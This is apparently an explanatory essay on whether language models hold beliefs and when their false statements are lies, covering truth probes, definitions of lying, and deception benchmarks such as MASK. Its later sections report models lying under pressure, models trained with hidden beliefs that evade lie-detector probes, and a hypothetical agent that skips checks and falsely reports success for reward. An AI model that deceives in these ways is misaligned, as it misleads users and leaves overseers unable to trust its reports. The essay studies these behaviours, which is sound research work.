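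In a harder test, they fitted the formula to two of the framings, or to two of the kinds of problem, and used it to predict the third. The predictions were still good for the strongest models but became much less accurate for the weak ones. This counts against the idea that the strong models have only learned a separate habit for each type of question.

Weak models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that this might be risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational. The strongest models mostly treated the three framings alike. For the best of them, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but that these don't work quite like probabilities.

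Every problem in the study was a single decision about one unknown fact with two possible answers, so the results may not apply to a long conversation or a task with many steps. The predictions also concern coherence, not accuracy, and a model could be perfectly coherent about a patient and still be wrong about him. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

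A hospital's risk calculator takes a patient's age and weight, prints a probability of kidney disease and recommends screening if the probability is above a threshold. Its recommendations always match its probabilities, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can answer that the calculator can't do other tasks, such as playing the game Werewolf, and that we need to talk about beliefs only when a system is coherent across many subjects. A representationalist would still want to examine the system's internal workings.

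The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model might work out its estimate afresh each time and get roughly the same result. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 sixteen times will keep getting 408, but she needn't have believed the answer was 408 before she started. Some dispositionalists might say that she was disposed to form the belief but didn't yet have it.

### Quasi-beliefs

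Researchers often want to discuss what a model believes without having this argument every time, but that isn't easy. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "belief-like representation" and then with "risk representations", and someone objects that models don't feel things.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests the term **quasi-belief**. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists offer the same condition as an account of real belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He thinks models have many quasi-beliefs because their behaviour is consistent enough to interpret, even if it is too inconsistent on some subjects.

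*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that even ELIZA could then count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Chalmers could say that this interpretation soon breaks down, because ELIZA asks about someone's mother and then does little with the answer. But that still makes the difference one of degree. I think the term is useful anyway, as long as people remember it is neutral. Someone who says that models have "only quasi-beliefs" is denying that they have real ones, and that needs an argument.

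### What would hold the belief

Suppose Alice tells a chat system that her sister has moved to Burundi, and ten minutes later it suggests flying there to see her. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares possible answers to the question of what, if anything, has formed a belief or quasi-belief about her sister.

It doesn't seem to be **the model**, if that means the weights. The weights didn't change when Alice mentioned her sister, and they are also used in many other conversations where her sister has never come up. Chalmers adds that a model behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character. It doesn't seem to be **the hardware** either, because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

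The remaining candidate for having beliefs is **the running conversation**, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also depends on computers in many places but is still considered real. A company may switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers to attribute quasi-beliefs to the whole thread, including both models. Beckmann and Butlin would count two virtual instances in that case.

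Goldstein and Lederman decide what to treat as the believer by asking what we can predict with a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires. They think the model as a whole fails this test. They also want to avoid dividing the system too finely, because if we treated every reply as the work of a separate believer, that believer's beliefs would not help us predict the next reply.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no continuing mind lasts through the conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores the results of its earlier processing and uses them for each new token. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 such connections link the 101st token to earlier processing. However, the same model could recompute these results from the transcript, so Birch can say that they add no information.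 The disagreement is then about whether a continuing mind needs more information than the transcript contains, or only the right causal connections.

Smolin and Wilder's branching test bears on whether to attribute beliefs to the model or to the conversation. They took 30 cases of each kind and had a model reason about each case five separate times. They then started five new runs from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability. The shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers to a case. If only the weights mattered, runs that shared their reasoning would agree no more closely than runs that didn't.

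In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after another. This usually worked to some extent, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted them better. So conversations with the same model have a good deal in common, but each can also develop views of its own. That fits the example of Alice's sister, where it makes sense to attribute the belief about her to one conversation, while the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda may be common to all of them. They ran these experiments only on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, not on the strongest models.

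The remaining candidate is **the character** the model plays. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chat systems as playing roles, and a single model can produce a great many characters. If Alice asks for a schoolboy who is hopeless at geography, the system may tell her that Tanzania is south of Rwanda. The schoolboy believes this in the way that characters in novels believe things. When the game ends, the system says "Burundi" again, so we can predict the whole conversation better if we suppose that the system believed all along that Burundi was south of Rwanda and was pretending.

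But the helpful assistant that Alice usually talks to may be a character too. Beckmann and Butlin say the role-play account could lead someone to deny that anything here has beliefs, since the model is nothing like an individual and the characters are short-lived products of role play. They think this underrates how stable some characters are. Developers now train models to play a particular assistant, which appears across many conversations. Researchers have also found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it an "evil" character on unrelated subjects.

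Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further possibilities seriously. The believer could be a character within one conversation, or a character that the model plays across many conversations. On the second view, the schoolboy and the assistant are different believers even if they appear in the same conversation, and the assistant who tells Alice about Burundi today is the same believer as the one who tells someone else tomorrow. The branching test can't decide between these views, because Smolin and Wilder varied the model's reasoning but not the character it was playing.

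## Whether beliefs can be found inside a model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers, without looking at its activations. Someone who thinks that a belief is an internal state would want to examine those activations. Researchers can record every number that a model computes while it reads a sentence, then change some of those numbers and run the model again. But it is hard to tell which of the numbers, if any, amount to a belief.

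There is some reason to expect a model to keep track of truth. A text is likely to call the claim an old misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth", but more likely to move on to the other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun". *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) points out that a model that can tell the two sentences apart will predict both continuations better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares training with evolution, which selects for reproduction but has still produced creatures that get many things right.

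### How a probe works

A model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. To look for truth in these numbers, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Collect sentences that are clearly true or clearly false.
2. Run each one through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer for the last word. Information passes only from earlier words to later ones, so the last word's activations are the ones that can reflect the whole sentence.
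3. Fit a probe that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations alone, without seeing the sentence.
4. Test the probe on new kinds of sentence.
5. Change the activations in the way that the probe associates with truth or falsehood, and see whether the model's output changes.

The simplest probes are linear. They calculate the probability that a sentence is true as

p = σ(θ·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, θ is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get θ·a. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations in that direction raises p. If p really tracks whether statements are true, researchers call this a truth direction.

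Suppose that a model had only two activations per sentence. The first is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The second is high when the sentence mentions Burundi and low when it mentions Tanzania, and the word "not" has no effect on it. The table compares a probe with weights (0.2, 0.6) and a probe with weights (2, 0), where b is 0 for both. (All these numbers are invented.)

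| Sentence | True? | Activations | Probe (0.2, 0.6) | Probe (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi is south of Rwanda | Yes | (1, 3) | 88% | 88% |
| Tanzania is south of Rwanda | No | (−1, −3) | 12% | 12% |
| Burundi is not south of Rwanda | No | (−1, 3) | 83% | 12% |
| Tanzania is not south of Rwanda | Yes | (1, −3) | 17% | 88% |

If the researcher trains only on the first two sentences, both probes fit the data equally well. But the first probe gets both negated sentences wrong.

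In the last step, the researcher intervenes by changing the activations for "Burundi is south of Rwanda" from (1, 3) to (−1, 3), then asks the model whether the sentence is true. If the answer is now no, the first number affects the model's answer. If changing the 3 to −3 instead makes no difference, the first probe relied mainly on a number that the model doesn't use for this question.

### Early searches for truth

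Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of them from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and they made a false version by replacing the number with one from another row. They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it was right 71% of the time on average for OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would get 50%. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly, it was right only 54% of the time.

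A neural network trained on a language model's activations might learn to recognise true sentences without relying much on information from the model. To check this, Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of network on activations from BERT, an older language model, and it was only 54% accurate. So the information seems to come from the larger models.

Their title is misleading, because the models were reading, not writing, most of these sentences, and reading a false sentence isn't lying. The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, with an accuracy of 56% to 64% depending on the layer. Accuracy rose to 71% when Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off for "true". Some of the labels were also debatable. For example, the human judges marked as false a claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, but it is true in winter.

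A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without any labels, so that the method might work even where people don't know the answer. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". Exactly one of the two must be right. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, these should add up to 1, so Burns and colleagues trained it to minimise

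[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is the consistency condition. The second is there because a probe that always gave 50% would be perfectly consistent. That probe has a penalty of 0.25. A probe that gives 90% to "Yes" and 20% to "No" has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 90% and 80% has a penalty of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones when its output had got worse, but this result comes from only one model. The method doesn't identify which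 of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling gave the higher score, so the probe could never score below 50%.

One method in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) finds a direction in a model's activations by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Marks and Tegmark then asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, changed the activations along this direction, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. They report that the directions they found affect what models output. But the direction for ordinary statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones. One explanation they considered was that models represent truth separately for several types of statement, with no single feature for truth.

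### What a probe may detect instead

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included hardly any negations. They rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers:

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Accuracy on science facts | Accuracy on companies |
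|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, not negated | Not negated | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Other topics, not negated | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated sentences from the other subject | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The original probe did worse than guessing on negated science facts. That would be expected if "not" made little difference to whatever it had detected, as with the first probe in the invented example. The last row is more surprising, because the probe had now been trained on the ordinary version of every science test sentence, as well as 550 negated sentences about companies, and it still did only slightly better than chance on the negated science facts.

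The method without labels failed too. Levinstein and Herrmann's version was right between 50% and 57% of the time, although its penalty was close to zero. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 97% and negated ones about 4%. A probe that labels a sentence true whenever it has no "not" satisfies the consistency condition perfectly, since each pair has one sentence of each kind. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of each kind, but that didn't work here. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment may exist, but they object more generally that other properties are just as consistent as truth. If most people believe one sentence in every pair and reject the other, a probe for what most people believe will meet the condition too.

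Even with labels, a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect that a sentence is widely believed, easy to verify online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. Similarly, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand. Researchers can add only so many sentences that are true but not widely believed, because they need labels that nobody would dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann found the statement that humans have five senses marked as true in the data. Many people believe it, but it isn't clearly true, so a probe for popular opinion would match that label better than a probe for truth.

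A probe might also detect what a particular person would believe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers collected 8,916 responses, had people review them, and ran eight existing probes on the models' activations. Many of the probes failed to pick out the false statements, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. So in earlier tests, the probes may have been responding partly to something that usually goes along with truth. But if the believer is the character the model plays, a probe that classified the conspiracy theorist's claims as true might be a good detector of that character's beliefs, even though it would fail as a truth detector.

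The models may still have had an internal representation of truth. In the invented example, the first activation matches the truth perfectly, but the first probe doesn't detect it.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

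The first standard is accuracy. The state should separate true claims from false ones on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because one reason for attributing beliefs to models is to explain why they perform so well. A weaker standard would require only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that it's very hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable after training on most of the internet. Accuracy is the standard with the best evidence behind it. Many probes do well on simple statements of fact, including those that picked out right answers the model failed to give.

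The evidence on coherence is much weaker. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high probability should give "Paris is not in France" a low one. It should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on sentences joined by "and". The failures on negated sentences count against the early probes. More recently, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's on several topics together and compared its results on the original statements and altered versions of them. It concludes that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. A state that changes when a statement is reworded is a poor candidate for a belief about what the statement says.

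Uniformity means that one method of reading the state should work for every subject. Azaria and Mitchell's results give this some support, since their probe worked on topics it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy for Llama 2 varied, though, from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Marks and Tegmark found different directions for ordinary and negated statements, which counts against uniformity. So does a 2025 paper by Waiss Azizian and colleagues, cited in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). According to its title, "the geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks". If the truth directions for two tasks are at right angles, moving the state along one doesn't change the other probe's reading.

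A system may not need to represent truth in the same way across all subjects to have beliefs. We would still attribute beliefs to Bob if we learned that his brain stores geography in one way and arithmetic in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model without this uniformity would have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity mainly for practical reasons. A probe is most useful on questions nobody can answer yet, and one that works only on the subjects it was trained on can't help there.

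The last standard is use, which requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is evidence of this. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes another intervention, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found activations associated with truthful answers and held them at high values. The model then gave more true answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This effect goes further than a change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". However, the same activations might make a model more cautious in general, which would also lead it to repeat fewer misconceptions.

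A belief should affect much more than a model's answers to questions about what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asking it what to take on a walk in the rain. If the model stops recommending an umbrella and suggests a newspaper, it was probably using the original state as a belief. One could do the same with "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and ask for directions from Kigali to Burundi. A route that no longer went south would be convincing evidence that the model had been using that state as a belief.

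Such tests are hard to interpret for beliefs. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But if the researcher changes a belief, the expected change in output depends on what the system is trying to do. A system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein say there are no comprehensive tests of use yet, partly because nobody understands a model's overall procedure well enough.

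They also think that if no internal state meets these standards, it won't be very helpful to say that models have beliefs. This seems too strong. They recommend looking inside partly because they think a model's behaviour is so limited. For example, economists can pay people to bet on what they think, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Yet Smolin and Wilder's strongest models bet in line with their stated probabilities without any money. If behaviour is that predictable, talk of beliefs may be useful even when no one can find a matching state. An interpretationist would be satisfied with that, but a representationalist still wouldn't know where the belief was.

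### Why information is not yet belief

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry some information, but showing that the model believes anything takes a further argument. A researcher can learn to tell very accurately from a tree's rings which years were wet, even though the tree has no beliefs about the weather.

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong. When the uncle says a price will rise, the nephew predicts a fall. The nephew's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe can be like the nephew, because it is trained to produce correct answers from whatever information it finds in the model. To know whether its answers match the model's beliefs, researchers have to find out how the model uses that information.

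Levinstein and Herrmann draw on three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The last condition is a problem for any probe trained on true and false labels. Suppose a model believes Tanzania is south of Rwanda. A good belief probe should show that the model takes this sentence to be true, but the researcher has labelled it false, so training penalises the probe for identifying the model's belief correctly. A probe that matched every label would misreport the beliefs of any model that was mistaken about some of the labelled sentences.

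Testing a belief probe properly requires a model whose beliefs are known and differ from what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models. Each had a hidden belief that showed up in its written reasoning and carried over to tasks outside its training. Cooney tried four lie detectors on them, including two activation probes. In a separate test of 31 models prompted to lie, all four had done better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the fourth detector, which read the model's reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements) of 82%.

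Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. The detector that read the written reasoning succeeded partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm that the beliefs were there. The test would also have left out any model whose belief never appeared in its reasoning.

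## When a false statement by a model is a lie

Even a perfect method for detecting beliefs wouldn't be enough to detect lies, because people can say things they believe to be false without lying. Actors do this on stage, and so do people who are being sarcastic. Philosophers disagree about what else a lie requires. Anyone who tests language models for lying has to choose a definition, and the choice affects which statements they count as lies.

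### Lying, deceiving and misleading

James Mahon sets out the traditional definition of lying in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). You lie to someone when you make a statement to them that you believe is false, intending them to believe it is true. If Bob thinks Burundi is south of Rwanda but tells Alice that Tanzania is, because he wants her to get the answer wrong, he has lied to her.

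Under this definition, a lie doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, Fascist guards question a prisoner about where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and they arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was.

A lie doesn't have to deceive anyone. A girl who says she has no homework when she knows she does has lied even if nobody believes her, whereas deceiving someone normally requires making them believe something false. People can also deceive without lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had glandular fever for the past fortnight. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary is trying to mislead John, but she hasn't lied, because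 she believes what she said. Keeping quiet wouldn't have been a lie either, because she would have made no statement.

A chat system could give a user a completely wrong idea by choosing which true things to tell her. A test for lies would miss this because each statement is true. Counting every false belief she picked up would catch it, but would also include honest mistakes.

### Whether a liar must intend to deceive

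The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student who has cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, and may even enjoy the thought that the dean knows he is guilty. Carson thinks this is still a lie.

He therefore leaves out the intention to deceive. On his definition, people lie if they make a false statement that they don't believe, in a setting where they warrant its truth, meaning they guarantee it at least implicitly. He is willing to drop the requirement that the statement be false. Andreas Stokke also does without the intention to deceive, and defines lying as insincere assertion.

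Carson says that warranting a statement involves inviting people to believe it, but Mahon points out that the student thinks the dean already knows the truth, so it's hard to see what the student is inviting the dean to believe. Carson could reply that the student is answerable for what he says in the dean's office, whatever he expects the dean to think. That seems right, but then warranting seems more like accepting responsibility than inviting belief, and people disagree about whether a chatbot can accept responsibility for anything.

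Carson's definition also excludes some statements that the traditional one includes. Suppose two negotiators each say "That is the highest I can go", and each knows that the other routinely misstates his limit. Carson says that neither warrants the statement, so neither is lying. Under the traditional definition, a negotiator who still hopes to fool the other is lying.

*Lying and Deception* considers the suggestion that the traditional definition of lying might still capture the lies that matter most, even if some lies aren't meant to deceive. People who worry about AI systems mostly worry about being misled, so they have some reason to prefer that definition.

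### Definitions made for machines

The traditional definition of lying requires beliefs and intentions, and people dispute whether language models have either. Some researchers avoid the dispute by defining deception without mentioning intention.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, draw on work by Peter Park and colleagues and by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues. They treat deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. They take the details of this definition from research on animals. For example, some birds act injured, and a predator that is deceived follows the bird and misses the nest. Biologists call this deception without deciding whether the bird intends anything.

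Taylor and Bergen set two conditions for a language model's output to count as a lie. First, the output must communicate the opposite of a truth that was available to the model in its training data or input. Second, it must be an output that would help the model carry out its instructions if a credulous reader acted on it.

Ward and colleagues keep the word "intention" but define it by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the idea with a game in which a defender is either strong or weak and an attacker can't tell which. An honest defender would resist when strong and retreat when weak. But defenders are seldom weak, so an attacker who meets resistance will assume that the defender is strong and stay away, and the defender therefore does better by resisting every time.

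The defender intends to keep the attacker away if it bluffs but would have been willing to play honestly had the attacker been certain to stay away anyway. More generally, a system intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed. A good poker program could meet this condition, so anyone who thinks intention requires consciousness will say that the condition describes something other than intention.

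Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs, regardless of the speaker's goals. In one of their tasks, a model tries to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. After each message, they ask a model what the buyer believes about the house and measure how far this is from the truth. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the others they tried. They report that models were deceptive in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed harmless. But a seller who mistakenly believed the house had a garage would get the same score as one who made the garage up.

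### One false sentence in five settings

Suppose that Alice is thinking of buying a digital map of Rwanda. The map wrongly shows Tanzania to the south, and a chat system tells her, "This map has passed every accuracy check." Here are five ways in which that could come about:

- **No information:** the system knows nothing about this map and produces a typical sentence from a product description.
- **Role play:** Alice has asked it to play a crooked map dealer.
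- **Sales:** a shop has given it the inspection report, which lists the mistake, and told it to sell as many maps as it can.
- **Reward:** the system is an agent that was supposed to run the checks. It skipped them, and its training rewards reports of success.
- **False source:** it looked the map up and repeated what the publisher's website says.

The table assumes that the system has beliefs, or at least that we can sensibly talk as though it did.

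| Setting | Traditional definition | Carson | Taylor and Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Not a lie | A lie on his broader wording, if the system warrants what it says | Not deception |
| Role play | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not deception |
| Sales | A lie, if it intends Alice to believe the claim | A lie, if a seller's claims carry a guarantee | Deception |
| Reward | Depends on what it is trying to bring about | A lie, if its reports carry a guarantee | Deception, if a reader's trust helps it to the reward |
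| False source | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not deception |

The "no information" case is awkward for Carson, who thinks people can lie by guaranteeing something they don't believe, even if they don't believe it to be false. On his view, a system with no opinion about the map would be lying if it guaranteed that the map was accurate, whereas on the traditional definition it would just be making things up.

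We can apply Ward's test to the sales case by imagining that Alice is certain to buy the map whatever the system says. If the system would then be willing to mention the failed check, it claimed a pass to make her buy. If it would still claim a pass, perhaps because it copies the style of other advertisements, it didn't intend to influence her in this sense.

The definitions differ most in the reward case. If the agent's reward depends on a person believing the report, the agent plausibly intends that person to believe it. But if the reward comes from a program that searches the report for the word "passed", nobody needs to believe the report. The agent is then much like Carson's student, who says he didn't cheat because saying so lets him avoid punishment. On Mahon's account, one also can't lie to a machine, though one can lie to a person through a machine, for instance by typing false answers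 into a bank's cash machine. So the agent's false report could be a lie on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one.

A system that repeats a false source isn't lying under any of these definitions, as long as it believes the source. If it had also read the inspection report and still passed on the publisher's claim, its case would be much like the sales system's.

### How the MASK benchmark measures lying

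Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, adopt the traditional definition of lying and count a model as lying when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to believe the statement. The full test has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The test has four steps:

1. **Apply pressure.** The researchers give the model a situation in which the truth would be inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for someone who would prefer a different figure. The prompt doesn't tell the model to lie.
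2. **Elicit a belief.** In separate conversations, they ask the model about the claim three times without any pressure. For yes-no claims, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. **Compare the statement with the belief.** Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program checks whether they match. If the model avoided the question under pressure, it counts as evasive and not as lying.
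4. **Compare the belief with the facts.** This gives the model's accuracy, which is separate from its honesty.

With the poverty rate, there are four possible results when the model has a belief and commits itself:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
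| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model is like Sartre's prisoner, because it says something true that contradicts its belief.

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often confuse honesty with accuracy. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information". A model could do better on such a test by learning more facts, while remaining just as willing to say what it believes to be false.

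They tested 30 widely used models. These are some of the results, as percentages of all examples:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

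Every model in the table dates from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently. But the results show that a model can rarely lie and still rarely be honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied least of all those tested, but it was also seldom explicitly honest. In 73% of cases it either avoided the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

This matters for the benchmark's best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, the share of examples without a lie, fell (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and when they did the same with the results from ten attempts, it disappeared. So there is good evidence that larger models didn't become more honest, but the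 evidence that they became less honest is weaker than the first correlation suggests.

The method is fairly reliable at comparing statements with beliefs. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic results matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been a lie. Its replies matched the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases. This suggests that GPT-4o could tell that the statement was false, though it may have worked that out only when asked.

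Ren and colleagues say that the intention to mislead is built into MASK's examples and that they don't test for it. The pressure prompts make it likely that someone would use the output to deceive, but the user might be the only one with that aim. Some prompts ask the model to write disinformation for other people to read. If a user asks for a false press release and the model writes it, the user isn't deceived, and it's unclear whether the model has told anyone anything. A human ghostwriter who knowingly did this would be doing something wrong, but one could argue that the client who published the text was the liar. MASK is therefore a good test of whether a model will contradict what it says in neutral settings, but a less direct test of whether it lies.

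Ren and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the lying, and neither came close to eliminating it. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 points. Training the models to move their activations in a direction associated with honesty raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

### Telling a model to lie

In Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues' *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), the researchers supply the intention themselves. They write the probability of lying as

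P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Here "lying intent" means that the prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompt may tell it to lie outright, or it may tell it to sell a product at any cost. They define hallucination as 1 − P(truth), the chance of a wrong answer when the prompt gives no such reason. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time when asked normally, but only 5% of the time when told to lie, the probability of hallucination is 5% and the probability of lying is 95%. (These figures are invented.)

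This comparison needs questions that the model can answer, because otherwise a wrong answer given under instructions to lie might be a mistake. In one experiment, Huan and colleagues used only questions that Llama 3.1 8B nearly always got right when asked normally and nearly always got wrong when told to lie. They then switched off some of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Switching off 12 heads lowered its rate of false answers to about the level of ordinary error. In one example, the model was asked for made-up answers and called Jeff Bezos a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it correctly said that he founded Amazon, despite the same request.

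Producing a false answer on request seems to involve parts of the model that ordinary mistakes don't depend on. Activations for honest mistakes also looked different from those for requested false answers, and were closer to those for true answers. This is evidence that falsehoods don't all have the same cause.

But most of these answers aren't lies on the traditional definition. Someone who types "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" has asked for a false answer and won't be misled by "Sydney". The model isn't lying on Carson's definition either, because it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. The heads might therefore be involved in following an instruction to answer falsely and have little to do with deception.

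The sales experiment comes closer to lying. A model spent three rounds trying to sell a product with known faults to a simulated buyer, and the researchers scored both its honesty and its sales success. Shifting the model's activations towards honesty generally lowered its sales score, but the score was still higher for a given level of honesty than the researchers could get by rewording its instructions. A buyer could end up with a false belief about the product, but the aim of making the sale came from the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted the buyer to believe what it said.

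### Falsehoods that nobody asked for

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception where the prompt gives the model no reason to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of facts about who can contact whom. For example:

- Lucy can contact Brenda.
- Brenda can contact Brandon.
- Anna can contact Alice.

Under the rules, contact passes along a chain, and one person can contact another only if the facts imply it. The correct answer to "Can Lucy contact Alice?" is no, because nothing connects Brandon to Anna. If the list had included that link, the answer would have been yes. The real lists had between 3 and 80 people, with the facts in random order, and the model had to answer with one word.

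Two scores take the place of intention and belief. The "deceptive intention score" measures whether a model favours one kind of mistake. In its simplest form it is

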